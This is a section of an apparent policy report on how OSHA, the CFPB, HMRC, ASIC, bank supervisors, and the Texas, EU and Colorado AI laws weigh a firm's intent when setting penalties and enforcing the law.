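Inspectors rarely call a violation wilful. SafetyRecord's *OSHA Enforcement in 2024*, an unofficial compilation that covers both federal inspectors and the states that run their own programmes, counts 633 wilful violations among 136,413, or about one in 215. It also counts 4,776 repeat violations and 79,258 serious ones. Wilful violations may be rare because few employers are wilful or because wilfulness is hard to prove, and the figures cannot show which. But inspectors cited repeat violations, which require only a record of an earlier violation, more than seven times as often as wilful ones, which require proof of the employer's state of mind.

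Heavy fines are unusual even after a death. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports a median federal penalty of $16,550 for a worker's death in the 2025 fiscal year. At least half of these penalties were therefore no higher than the maximum for a single serious violation. If a wilful breach of a specific safety standard kills a worker, OSHA can refer the employer for prosecution, and a first conviction carries up to six months in prison. Prosecutors have brought only 144 such cases since 1970.

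The number of wilful violations recorded also depends on the regulator's effort. Stone Update's *Slower Pace Seen in OSHA Inspections* reports data released by Senator Elizabeth Warren showing that wilful violations fell 42% at a time when the Trump administration was closing OSHA offices. Employers are unlikely to have become so much more careful so quickly. Wilful citations require more evidence than others, so they may be the first to decline when an agency has fewer staff.

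### The Severe Violator Enforcement Program

Since 2010 OSHA has run a separate programme for the employers it considers most resistant to the law. *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* (2022) sets the current terms. OSHA places an employer in the programme if an inspector finds a wilful, repeat or failure-to-abate violation directly related to a worker's death, or to an incident that put at least three employees in hospital. Without such an accident, the employer must have two of these violations, both of high gravity, to be included. OSHA also includes any employer it fines separately for each instance of a violation, a practice it reserves for egregious cases.

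OSHA describes employers in its Severe Violator Enforcement Program as having shown "indifference" to their obligations. But repeat and failure-to-abate violations are enough to place an employer in the program, so the agency often infers indifference from the employer's record without having to prove it.

OSHA publishes the list of severe violators and must reinspect each one within two years of the citation becoming final. If it suspects a wider problem, it also inspects the employer's other sites, choosing up to ten at random if there are more than ten. It may write to the company's president, issue a press release, or ask a court to order compliance. In settlements, it asks employers to do more than fix the hazard, for example by hiring a safety consultant or applying the agreement to the whole company.

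An employer can leave the programme three years after proving that it has fixed the hazards, if it has paid its fines, kept to any settlement and passed a further inspection. It can leave after two years if it sets up a full safety management system and an independent, OSHA-approved expert confirms that the system works. The programme closely resembles the target list in Harrington's model, where the prospect of release gives a firm a reason to comply even if the fine does not. The three-year wait probably weakens that reason, since firms give less weight to more distant relief.

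The programme also addresses the problem Scholz identified, that tit-for-tat fails when a firm doubts it will deal with the regulator again. An ordinary employer can expect decades to pass before a second visit, while a severe violator should get one within two years.

But OSHA often could not find severe violators to inspect them again. OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program White Paper* (2013) followed the 191 cases on the list at the end of September 2011. By the following February, OSHA had completed 39 follow-up inspections and given up on 56 others. Construction firms accounted for 52 of the 56. Most had 25 or fewer staff, and they had moved to another site, closed down or stopped the work that led to the citation. In construction, three out of four attempts ended this way, compared with about one in seven elsewhere. Many of the construction firms had agreed in settlements to tell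 OSHA about their next project but did not, and others sent their citations back unopened.

Employers also fight to stay off the list. At the end of September 2011, 44% of the cases were under contest, against a national rate of 8%. Another 19 employers had contested their citations and already settled, so more than half had contested at some point. OSHA noted that the national figure includes employers who received a single minor citation, whereas every severe violator faces heavy sanctions. That is a fair explanation, but it also means a regulator should expect disputes when it attaches serious consequences to a label. A dispute gives the employer time, because OSHA cannot do the follow-up inspection or use the citation as the basis for a repeat violation until the citation becomes final.

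Between September 2011 and February 2012, 11 of the 191 cases came off the list because a settlement or ruling had deleted or downgraded the citations. Another 66 were still under contest, so the share eventually removed was probably higher than 6%. OSHA says such cases should never have qualified, since its staff may downgrade a citation in a settlement only when the evidence changes the facts. It later reminded its offices of this rule, which suggests that it saw at least a risk of staff downgrading citations in exchange for other concessions.

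Maryland Occupational Safety and Health's *FY 2025 State OSHA Annual Report (SOAR)* shows that, across all kinds of violation, more than 95% stood as issued. The share may be lower for wilful violations, because employers have much more to gain by contesting them.

OSHA concluded that the programme was "off to a strong start" and noted that no follow-up inspection had produced a new severe-violator case. That is modest evidence, because it rests on 39 inspections of employers OSHA could find. The evaluation measured inspections and settlements, but did not test whether injuries fell. ISHN later quoted MIT professor Thomas Kochan as saying there "hasn't been a really good objective evaluation". The magazine also reported that only about one in 200 employers with a death at work in 2015 were added to the list.

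The list has grown since. When OSHA widened the entry criteria in 2022, Construction Dive reported that the list held roughly 500 employers and that the agency expected 80 to 100 more each year. More cases could again leave OSHA unable to keep up with follow-up inspections, a problem for which the Labor Department's inspector general criticised the programme's predecessor in 2009.

### What inspections achieve

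Evidence on whether OSHA's inspections make workplaces safer is about enforcement in general, and bears only indirectly on the treatment of intent. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) examines a scheme in which OSHA sends letters to selected workplaces and inspects some of them. The study used a trial in which OSHA assigned workplaces to letters or inspections at random, and a regression discontinuity, which compares workplaces just above and just below a cut-off for selection because they should otherwise be much alike. It looked for effects on compliance and on health and safety, and tested whether merely being in line for an inspection made a difference.

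Neither method found a statistically significant effect. Peto and colleagues caution that enforcement may still have had some benefit, though it is unlikely to exceed the upper end of their estimates. The study also measured short-term effects, and a factory may need more than a few months to replace its machines.

The result does not contradict Scholz's finding that safety improved after inspections that led to penalties, because the later study averaged over all inspections, including those that found little. The workplaces where inspectors find the worst problems may have the most room to improve, in which case some of the improvement Scholz found would have come from the repairs rather than the fine.

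Neither study separated employers by state of mind. An inspection might greatly improve safety at a firm that had overlooked a hazard but have no effect at one that had knowingly accepted it, and the average across both kinds of firm could be close to zero. To learn whether the wilful label itself changes behaviour, OSHA would need to compare employers with similar hazards and similar fines, only some of whom had received the label. That comparison is difficult because, under OSHA's penalty rules, the label and the larger fine nearly always come together.

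## Financial enforcement: graded penalties and reluctance to use them

OSHA has one label for everything from recklessness to a deliberate breach, and its inspectors seldom use it. Financial and tax authorities often divide the same range of conduct into several grades, each with its own penalty, and their cases show how much argument the grades cause. But in some of the costliest failures in financial regulation, regulators in Australia and the United States knew that something was wrong and were slow to act, and misreading a firm's state of mind played little part.

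### Daily penalties in American consumer finance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces US federal law on loans, debt collection and similar services. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, caps the penalty for each day a violation lasts. Congress set the cap at $5,000 for any violation, $25,000 for a reckless one and $1 million for a knowing one. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Inflation Adjustments* (2025) raised these amounts to $7,217, $36,083 and $1,443,275. The 2025 amounts still apply. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told federal agencies not to increase penalties because of the same missing inflation figure that froze OSHA's fines.

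The maximum penalty for a knowing violation is therefore 200 times the basic maximum and 40 times the maximum for a reckless one. The actual penalty can be far lower, because the court or the CFPB must weigh the violator's resources, good faith and record, and the harm to customers.

The lender CashCall moved from one penalty tier to the next while treating its borrowers the same way. Many states cap interest rates, so CashCall arranged for a company on a Sioux reservation to issue loans at 89% to 169% interest, and bought each loan a few days later. The contracts stated that tribal law applied. An expert in Indian law warned CashCall that the plan "should work but likely won't". The CFPB sued in December 2013 because the loans were invalid in the 13 states at issue, so CashCall was collecting money that borrowers did not legally owe.

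The trial judge decided that CashCall had not been reckless, because it had consulted respected lawyers and no court had clearly ruled out the scheme. He set a penalty of $10.3 million at the lowest tier. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. CashCall, Inc* (Miller, 2022), the appeals court called that conclusion debatable but let it stand for the early years. By August 2013, several states had taken action and CashCall's lawyers were recommending that it stop. It stopped buying new loans but kept collecting on the old ones for three more years. The appeals court held that from September 2013 the danger of breaking the law was so obvious that CashCall must have been aware of it.

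The trial judge then recalculated the penalty in the Central District of California's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. CashCall, Inc* (2023), using the inflation-adjusted reckless rate for the last 304 days:

773 days × $5,000 = $3,865,000

792 days × $25,000 = $19,800,000

304 days × $31,616 = $9,611,264

The penalties totalled $33,276,264. The judge wrote that CashCall's conduct "approached a knowing violation". If he had found that it was one, the maximum penalty for the 1,096 days from September 2013 would have been about $1.18 billion. A potential penalty that large gives a firm strong reason to contest a finding that it acted knowingly, and a regulator or judge may prefer to apply the tier below.

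The largest sum in the case did not depend on state of mind. The appeals court held that an order to repay customers requires no proof of bad faith, and the trial judge awarded more than $134 million (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026, more than twelve years after the CFPB sued (Orrick, *U.S. Supreme Court denies lender's cert. petition*, 2026).

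Another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit (2021), overturned a finding of recklessness. The defendants, who included several lawyers, had charged homeowners advance fees for help in renegotiating their mortgages. A federal rule bans such fees but exempts lawyers who are practising law, and the defendants thought the exemption covered them. The court held that it did not, but called the question "a legitimate one". It said a firm is reckless only if it should have seen a high or obvious risk that its conduct was illegal. A firm with a mistaken but arguable reading of the law therefore stays in the lowest penalty tier, which could matter a good deal where a law is new and few courts have interpreted it.

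Once the defendants were no longer classed as reckless, Conley (2022) had to reset the penalties in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. The Mortgage Law Group, LLP* under a ceiling 80% lower, and over slightly fewer days. But the four penalties he had originally set at the reckless tier fell by only 41% to 55%. One lawyer's went from $11.35 million to $5.19 million. Conley had first charged 15% to 20% of the reckless maximum, and now charged half of the basic maximum, noting that the facts behind his view of the case had not changed. He also halved the refunds to customers because the defendants had not been reckless, which is hard to reconcile with the CashCall ruling that repayment does not depend on blame.

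In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld reckless-tier penalties in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Kaine Wen*, along with an order to repay $95 million. But graded penalties have no effect unless the agency brings cases. Vought, who runs the White House budget office, also became the CFPB's acting director in February 2025, and the agency dropped many of its pending lawsuits that year.

### The British tax scale

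HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, sets penalties as a percentage of the tax that an error could have cost the state. According to HMRC's *Penalties for inaccuracies in returns and documents*, a taxpayer who took reasonable care pays no penalty. An error is careless if the taxpayer did not take reasonable care, deliberate if they knew the return was wrong when they sent it, and "deliberate and concealed" if they also took active steps to hide the error, such as creating a false invoice.

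| Type of error | Highest rate | Lowest rate if the taxpayer reports it before expecting discovery | Lowest rate if the taxpayer reports it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| Deliberate | 70% | 20% | 35% |
| Deliberate and concealed | 100% | 30% | 50% |

The taxpayer's response decides where in the range the penalty falls. HMRC starts at the top and moves towards the bottom, giving up to 30% of the possible reduction for explaining the error, 40% for helping to work out the amount and 30% for opening the records. Cooperation can therefore outweigh the label that sets the range. A company that confesses early to a concealed error and cooperates fully can receive a 30% penalty, the same as a careless company that does not cooperate.

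Suppose a software error lasts for 100 days and brings a company 100,000 that it should not have had. If the money came from illegal charges to American borrowers, the CFPB's scale applies, and if it came from underpaid British tax, HMRC's does. In the tax case, assume that HMRC found the error and that the company earned 70% of the possible reduction. The rate for a careless error is then

30% − 0.7 × (30% − 15%) = 19.5%

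The same calculation for the other grades gives these results:

| The company's state of mind | CFPB, maximum penalty | HMRC, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| It took reasonable care | $721,700 | None |
| Careless | $721,700 | £19,500 |
| Reckless | $3,608,300 | £19,500 |
| Knowing | $144,327,500 | £45,500 |
| Knowing, and it hid the error | $144,327,500 | £65,000 |

The CFPB's penalty ceilings don't depend on the size of the gain, so a court has to reduce the penalty to a proportionate amount. HMRC's scale keeps penalties proportionate automatically, but it has no reckless grade. Under HMRC's definition, a company that suspected its return was wrong and sent it anyway has been careless. That may change, because HMRC's *Introducing a criminal offence for making reckless untrue statements or declarations* (2026) proposes a reckless offence for taxes such as income tax, and the government has said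 it will consider whether civil penalties should follow.

HMRC's top rate is also low for a violation that is easy to hide. A company that conceals £100,000 of tax and is charged the full 100% penalty pays £200,000, including the tax. Leaving aside interest and prosecution, concealment therefore saves money on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%. For some taxes HMRC charges up to 200% when the money is in a country that shares little information, which lowers the break-even chance to 33%. This is one of the few penalty scales that take the difficulty of detection into account.

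If an error is deliberate, HMRC can monitor the taxpayer more closely, publish their name or open a criminal investigation, as well as charging a penalty. It can suspend the penalty for a careless error for up to two years and cancel it if the taxpayer meets agreed conditions.

### Applying and revising the British labels

HMRC seems to find deliberate errors far more often than OSHA finds wilful ones. Tax Journal's *HMRC issues penalties for inaccuracies* reports about 18,500 penalties for careless errors in 2021/22, more than 10,500 for deliberate ones and more than 1,000 for concealed ones, so over a third were for deliberate errors. However, James Cowper Kreston's *HMRC increase number of inaccuracy penalties for errors in returns and documents* (2022) puts the total at 89,000, with 80% suspended, which would lower the share to about 13%. Excluding the suspended penalties does not explain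 the difference between the two totals.

The number of deliberate penalties also changes too quickly to measure taxpayers' honesty. Tax Journal's *HMRC targets deliberate errors* (2018) reports more than 36,700 in 2017/18, over twice as many as five years earlier, while careless penalties fell. Kevin Igoe, of the insurer PfP, pointed out that HMRC collects more money when it labels an error deliberate, and that more deliberate penalties need not mean more errors. By 2021/22 the number had dropped to about 11,500. The pandemic and HMRC's priorities probably explain more of this than any change in taxpayers' intentions.

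Taxpayers can challenge the label before a tribunal. Mondaq's *How taxpayer behaviour shapes Schedule 24 penalties* describes the test for concealment as whether the taxpayer prevented the error from being visible. Destroying records or giving investigators a false explanation would meet that test.

*Reform of behavioural penalties* (2025), an HMRC consultation paper, acknowledges that working out a taxpayer's behaviour can be costly and slow for both sides. It also notes that the law treats each error in isolation, so a taxpayer's record makes no difference to the penalty. OSHA, by contrast, applies a heavy multiplier to penalties for repeat violations. HMRC suggested replacing most of the grades with one low penalty for any error and a heavier one for conscious evasion.

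According to the summary of responses to HMRC's *Reform of behavioural penalties* (2025), most respondents preferred to keep the grades and simplify them. Many thought the alternative put too much of the burden of proof on taxpayers. The government agreed to improve the existing system. It plans tougher penalties for deliberate errors and may replace suspended penalties with a warning for a first careless error. A warning would be cheaper to administer, because HMRC often has to take taxpayers' word that they have met a suspension's conditions.

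Draft legislation of 13 July 2026 would make one kind of intent much easier to prove. At present, if a taxpayer discovers an innocent error in a past return and does nothing, HMRC treats the error as careless. Under the draft, taxpayers would have to take reasonable steps to correct an error once they knew of it, and HMRC would treat a failure to do so as deliberate (Tax Journal, *The new duty to correct tax return errors*). In *New taxpayer duty to correct errors in tax returns*, the tax lawyers Craggs and Williams (2026) accept that such a duty sounds reasonable but regard its link to penalties as a significant development. HMRC would have to show when the taxpayer learned of the error and what they did next, rather than what they were thinking when they filed the return. A company's emails and audit reports are much better evidence of those later events.

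### ASIC and the Hayne Royal Commission

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies, lending and financial advice. It could sue for civil penalties, ban people from the industry and cancel licences, but with the large banks it relied mostly on negotiation. A bank would agree to compensate customers, often after long discussions, and ASIC would publish a press release. Sometimes the bank also paid an infringement notice, a small fixed penalty that involves no admission of guilt, or gave an enforceable undertaking, a promise that ASIC can ask a court to enforce.

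In December 2017 the Australian government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, into misconduct by banks and other financial firms. Its head, the former High Court judge Kenneth Hayne, concluded in his interim report of September 2018 that misconduct had either gone unpunished or brought consequences that did not match its seriousness. The conduct regulator, ASIC, rarely went to court, and the separate regulator responsible for the banks' financial soundness never did. The penalties under infringement notices were immaterial to a large bank. Hayne wrote that ASIC's starting point seemed to be "How can this be resolved by agreement?", and he thought a conduct regulator could not start there.

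Several large firms charged customers for financial advice that they never provided. In April 2018 ASIC accepted undertakings over such fees from Commonwealth Bank and ANZ. Each bank made a community benefit payment of A$3 million on top of compensating customers. If a bank expects only to return the money and add a small payment, it has little to lose by taking the money.

ASIC did misjudge intent in one prominent case, because the firm misled it. AMP, the group that charged dead customers, had also charged living ones for advice they did not receive, and told ASIC that this was an administrative error. ASIC therefore thought AMP was incompetent rather than calculating. In April 2018 an AMP executive admitted to the Commission that some of the charging had been a deliberate business practice and that AMP had repeatedly made false or misleading statements to ASIC about it.

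In most of the failures Hayne described, ASIC had evidence of a breach and chose to negotiate, so a better test of the firm's intent would have changed little. Ayres and Braithwaite had argued that persuasion works when firms know the regulator can impose severe sanctions if they don't cooperate, but the banks had little reason to expect ASIC to use its sanctions.

In October 2018 ASIC adopted a "why not litigate?" approach, under which staff had to justify not going to court once they were satisfied that a breach was more likely than not and that a case would serve the public interest. It also set up a separate Office of Enforcement in 2019. Hayne's final report, in February 2019, recommended that ASIC start by asking whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach, and that it rarely use infringement notices against large companies. The next month, a new law raised the maximum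 civil penalty for many breaches by a company from A$1 million to the greatest of A$10.5 million, three times the benefit gained, or 10% of annual turnover (capped at A$525 million).

Litigation can go badly for a regulator, as it did when ASIC sued Westpac over home loans. Westpac's automated system had assessed borrowers using a standard estimate of living costs instead of the expenses they declared. The two sides agreed on a penalty of A$35 million in 2018, but the judge refused to approve it. ASIC then lost at trial in 2019 and on appeal in 2020. The defeats embarrassed ASIC, but they also showed that the settlement would have penalised Westpac for conduct that the courts considered lawful. A negotiated penalty can be too harsh as well as too lenient when no court has tested the law.

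ASIC had dropped the slogan by 2021. That August the government issued a new statement of expectations, which emphasised economic recovery after the pandemic, and ASIC described litigation as one of a full range of tools. ASIC has not entirely returned to its earlier approach. In September 2025 ANZ agreed to A$240 million in penalties for several kinds of misconduct, including failing to answer hundreds of customers who asked for help with financial hardship. But in July 2024 a Senate committee concluded that ASIC was still failing to investigate and prosecute enough misconduct, and recommended splitting the regulator in two.

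A study by Choi, Chen, Wright and Wu offers some support for ASIC's gentler methods. It found that ASIC's responsive approach improved companies' disclosure, the information they publish for investors. This need not conflict with Hayne's findings. Disclosures are public, so ASIC can read the next one and see whether the company has improved, which is the condition for cooperation in Scholz's model. Fees for services that nobody provided are recorded in the firm's own accounts, and the firm loses income when it stops charging them. Persuasion is likely to work better for disclosure than for these fees, and a deployer's review of AI recommendations looks more like the fee problem.

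### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors depend even more on persuasion than ASIC did. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, write confidential findings about problems a bank must fix, called "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". If the bank is slow to fix them, the supervisors can lower its rating, negotiate a private agreement, or issue a public order or a fine.

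Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The following month, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, of how it had supervised the bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

The bank's assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, which moved it to a stricter programme with a new team of supervisors. In late 2021 the team issued six findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. In August 2022 it rated the bank's governance and controls as deficient and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement near the bottom of the supervisors' pyramid. The memorandum was still unfinished when the bank collapsed seven months later.

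Supervisors did even less about the risk from rising interest rates, which cut the value of the long-term bonds the bank had bought with its deposits. From 2020 onwards, they noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk, but they were still planning to lower its rating for it when the bank failed. In April 2022, when the bank's model showed too much risk, managers changed the assumption about how long depositors would leave their money. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. Such a change can be honest if new data support it, but Barr's review found the support poor.

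Whether the managers were reckless or merely overconfident made little difference to what the supervisors should have done, because the danger to the bank was the same. Barr's review found that the supervisors had underestimated that danger as the bank grew and, once they had identified problems, had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. It did not blame them for misjudging the bank's intentions. Staff told the reviewers of pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, although no formal policy required it. Barr proposed faster escalation, including extra capital or liquidity requirements for banks with weak risk management.

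The Federal Reserve has since changed direction. Michelle Bowman, who replaced Barr as vice chair for supervision in June 2025, announced a plan to cut the supervision staff by about 30%. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve published principles that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and paperwork. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this approach, since its supervisors had 31 findings open but had done little about interest rates. But focusing on the right risks does not ensure that supervisors will escalate when a bank ignores them. Also in November 2025, the Federal Reserve changed its rating rules so that a large bank with a single rating in the milder of two deficient grades can still count as well managed. In August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had exactly one such rating.

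## How AI laws treat a deployer's intent

Under the CFPB's and HMRC's scales, a firm's state of mind mostly affects the size of its penalty. AI laws vary widely in how much weight they give intent. Texas made it part of the offence, so a deployer that did not mean to discriminate has not broken the law. In the European Union (EU), regulators consider intent when they set the fine. Colorado's new law gives every deployer the same duties, and intent mainly affects whether a violator gets a second chance.

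### Texas: no offence without intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now a chapter of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. It bans developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, such as people of a particular race, sex, age or religion. The discrimination must already be illegal under state or federal law, so the Act adds a penalty to existing bans without widening them.

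Under the Texas Act, a worse result for one group than for another, which lawyers call a disparate impact, is not enough by itself to prove intent. Suppose an employer's software rejects 60% of women and 30% of men. The attorney general, who alone enforces the Act, can use the gap as evidence but also needs other evidence, such as an email about wanting fewer women, or a record that someone chose a setting after seeing its effect on women. The sponsor's statement that the Texas Legislature published with the bill mentions AI systems that may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias. The intent test excludes those systems, although federal employment law still allows some challenges to unequal effects without proof of intent.

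The Texas Act does not define intent. An employer that buys software to keep women out clearly intends to discriminate. It is less clear whether an employer does if it knows the software scores women lower and keeps using it because it is cheap. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the US Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose under the Constitution means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If Texas courts adopt that reading, the Act will cover employers that use software in order to disadvantage a group, but not those that only know it has that effect.

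After someone complains through an online form, the attorney general can demand information from a deployer about the system's purpose, the types of data it uses, its outputs, the metrics used to evaluate it, its known limitations, and how the deployer monitors it and deals with problems. The attorney general can also demand any other documents the investigation reasonably needs, which might include purchase records and internal messages. The metrics and known limitations could show what the deployer knew. The descriptions of purpose are weaker evidence, because the deployer writes them for the investigation. But people complain only if they suspect something, and although the Act requires government agencies and health-care providers to disclose some uses of AI, it doesn't require this of private employers or lenders.

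If the attorney general decides that a deployer has violated the Act, the deployer gets written notice and 60 days to cure the violation. The attorney general cannot sue if, within that time, the deployer fixes the violation and sends a statement with supporting documents and any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat. The cure period applies to every violation, including deliberate discrimination. An employer that set its software to reject women could therefore use it until a notice arrived, remove the setting on day 59 and pay nothing, if that counts as a cure.

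Whether it counts also affects the penalty. A deployer pays $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have cured but didn't, or for breaking a promise made in its written statement. An uncurable violation costs $80,000 to $200,000, and a continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The Act does not explain what makes a violation uncurable. The employer described earlier, which rejected three applicants because of their religious school, can change its software for future applicants, but the three may have lost the job to somebody else. If each rejection is a separate, uncurable violation, the employer owes between $240,000 and $600,000. If each is curable, it owes at most $36,000.

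The Act also gives deployers several defences. It presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, and the attorney general has to rebut this. A defendant is not liable if somebody else used its system in a forbidden way, or if it discovered the violation through testing, feedback, or following a state agency's guidelines. Discovering the violation through an internal review also protects a defendant that substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

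These defences would suit an offence of carelessness better than one of intent, since a firm that planned to discriminate already knows it is doing so. They could still help a large company whose auditors caught its recruiters using a discriminatory setting. The Texas defence, as worded, requires only that the company discover the violation, whereas OSHA's protection for voluntary audits depends on the company promptly fixing what it finds.

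In Texas, after a court finds a violation, the attorney general can recommend further action by the agency that licenses the firm. The agency can then impose a penalty of up to $100,000, or suspend or revoke the licence. On paper, Texas has most of an enforcement pyramid, from a notice at the base to loss of the licence at the top.

There were no reports of any action under the Act by early June 2026. The Texas attorney general sued OpenAI in October, but under the state's deceptive trade practices laws. The case concerns how OpenAI markets ChatGPT, rather than decisions about applicants or borrowers (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

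### The European Union: intent affects the fine

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where a contract makes such a decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

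A deployer can breach Article 22 of the GDPR regardless of its intent, even if a person signs off on the decision. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Under the GDPR, intent matters when the regulator considers a fine. Article 83 lists "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among eleven factors, alongside the harm, the firm's record, its cooperation and any money it gained. The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or, for a company, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Unlike the CFPB's maximums, this one does not rise with intent. It also applies to a firm that disobeys the regulator's order, even if the maximum for the original breach was half as high. Regulators can warn, reprimand, order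 changes or ban the processing, and can impose a fine as well as or instead of these measures. The GDPR therefore has the levels of a pyramid, but regulators can start at any of them.

The main ruling on intent, the Court of Justice (CJEU) judgment in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), concerned a landlord's archive and did not involve AI. Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company with about 163,000 homes, kept former tenants' payslips, tax records and bank statements in a system that could not delete them. Berlin's data protection authority inspected the company in June 2017 and told it to erase the documents by the end of the year. The company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons, and later promised a new system. When inspectors returned in March 2019, the company had retired the old system but had not moved the data. That October the authority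 fined it about €14.4 million for an intentional breach.

A Berlin court closed the case in 2021 because, in its view, German law allowed such a fine only if the authority had traced the breach to a manager. The CJEU rejected this requirement. A company is liable for breaches by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, and the regulator does not have to identify that person or show that the board knew. This avoids the main weakness of the English "directing mind" rule.

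The CJEU rejected an argument from the German, Estonian and Norwegian governments that countries should be free to fine companies without proving fault. A fine under the GDPR requires an intentional or negligent breach. A deployer is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not know that it was breaking the GDPR. A deployer that had no way of noticing its breach could escape a fine, but the ruling does not stop a regulator from ordering it to change its conduct.

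The Berlin court reconsidered the case and in June 2026 reduced the fine to €900,000, about 6% of the original. Meyer (2026) reports the court's reasons in *Newsletter data protection 07/2026*. Deutsche Wohnen was at fault because it could reasonably have deleted the data in time. But the company had hired auditors, consultants and IT specialists to adapt its systems, and the breach was confined to the GDPR's first months. In *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026), the regulator welcomed the finding of a breach and pointed out that it had warned the company, without success, before imposing the fine.

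The regulator treated the slow repair as an intentional failure, while the court gave the company credit for its efforts. The judgment came almost seven years after the fine and was still not final in July 2026.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 26 (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. These duties apply regardless of intent, but they should make intent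 easier to prove, because a deployer that monitors its software as the Act requires cannot plausibly say it never saw the results.

Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The factors that affect a fine include "the intentional or negligent character" of the breach, but it is an open question whether a fine requires fault. In Deutsche Wohnen, the CJEU relied partly on a nearly identical phrase in the GDPR to hold that GDPR fines do require fault. But it also relied on the GDPR leaving countries no discretion over the conditions for a fine, whereas the AI Act requires each country to write its own penalty rules.

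Deployers originally had until August 2026 to comply with these duties, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

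### Colorado: the same duties for everyone

Colorado first tried to regulate carelessness through its 2024 AI Act, which required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the systems' impact every year. The AI company xAI challenged the Act in federal court. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce it when it was due to take effect in summer 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In May 2026 the state replaced the Act with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. Because the new law has no duty of care, xAI's case may never produce a ruling on whether a state can impose one.

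Under the new law, a deployer must give notice before it uses software that materially influences a decision about someone's job, loan, home, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. A prominent notice on a website can be enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the software's role. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

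The law is unusually specific about this review. The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the software's output and its limits. They must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". A doctor who signs a batch of refusals without opening the files would not meet these requirements. However, the requirements apply only when a person asks for a review after a refusal, so someone can still sign the original decision as a matter of routine. Medicare Advantage patients seldom appeal, which suggests that relatively few people may ask for a review.

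A deployer could comply with all of these rules and still use software that discriminates. Colorado leaves such cases to its existing discrimination laws, but adds a requirement that courts divide responsibility between the deployer and the developer according to their relative fault. A deployer that bought a tool in good faith may owe less than one that asked the developer for a discriminatory feature. Colorado also generally bars contracts that make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

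In Colorado, intent also affects enforcement, which again belongs only to the attorney general. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. If the attorney general thinks a violation is curable, the deployer gets 60 days to fix it, but the attorney general can skip this step if the deployer violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. Texas's discrimination ban applies only to intentional violators, yet all of them get 60 days. Colorado's approach is closer to the logic of the pyramid. Because repeated violations are enough to skip the 60-day period, Colorado's attorney general can often act on the firm's record, as OSHA does with repeat violations.

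Colorado's cure rule expires at the start of 2030. Until then the attorney general must report each year, beginning in January 2028, how many cure periods the office offered and how many deployers failed to meet them. Few regulators publish figures like these, which could show how deployers respond to a first warning. The figures may be small, though, because the state budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the new law in the financial year that began in July 2026. The main duties apply for only half of that year, but this is still very little money for investigating employers, lenders and landlords across a state.

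### Three deployers under three laws

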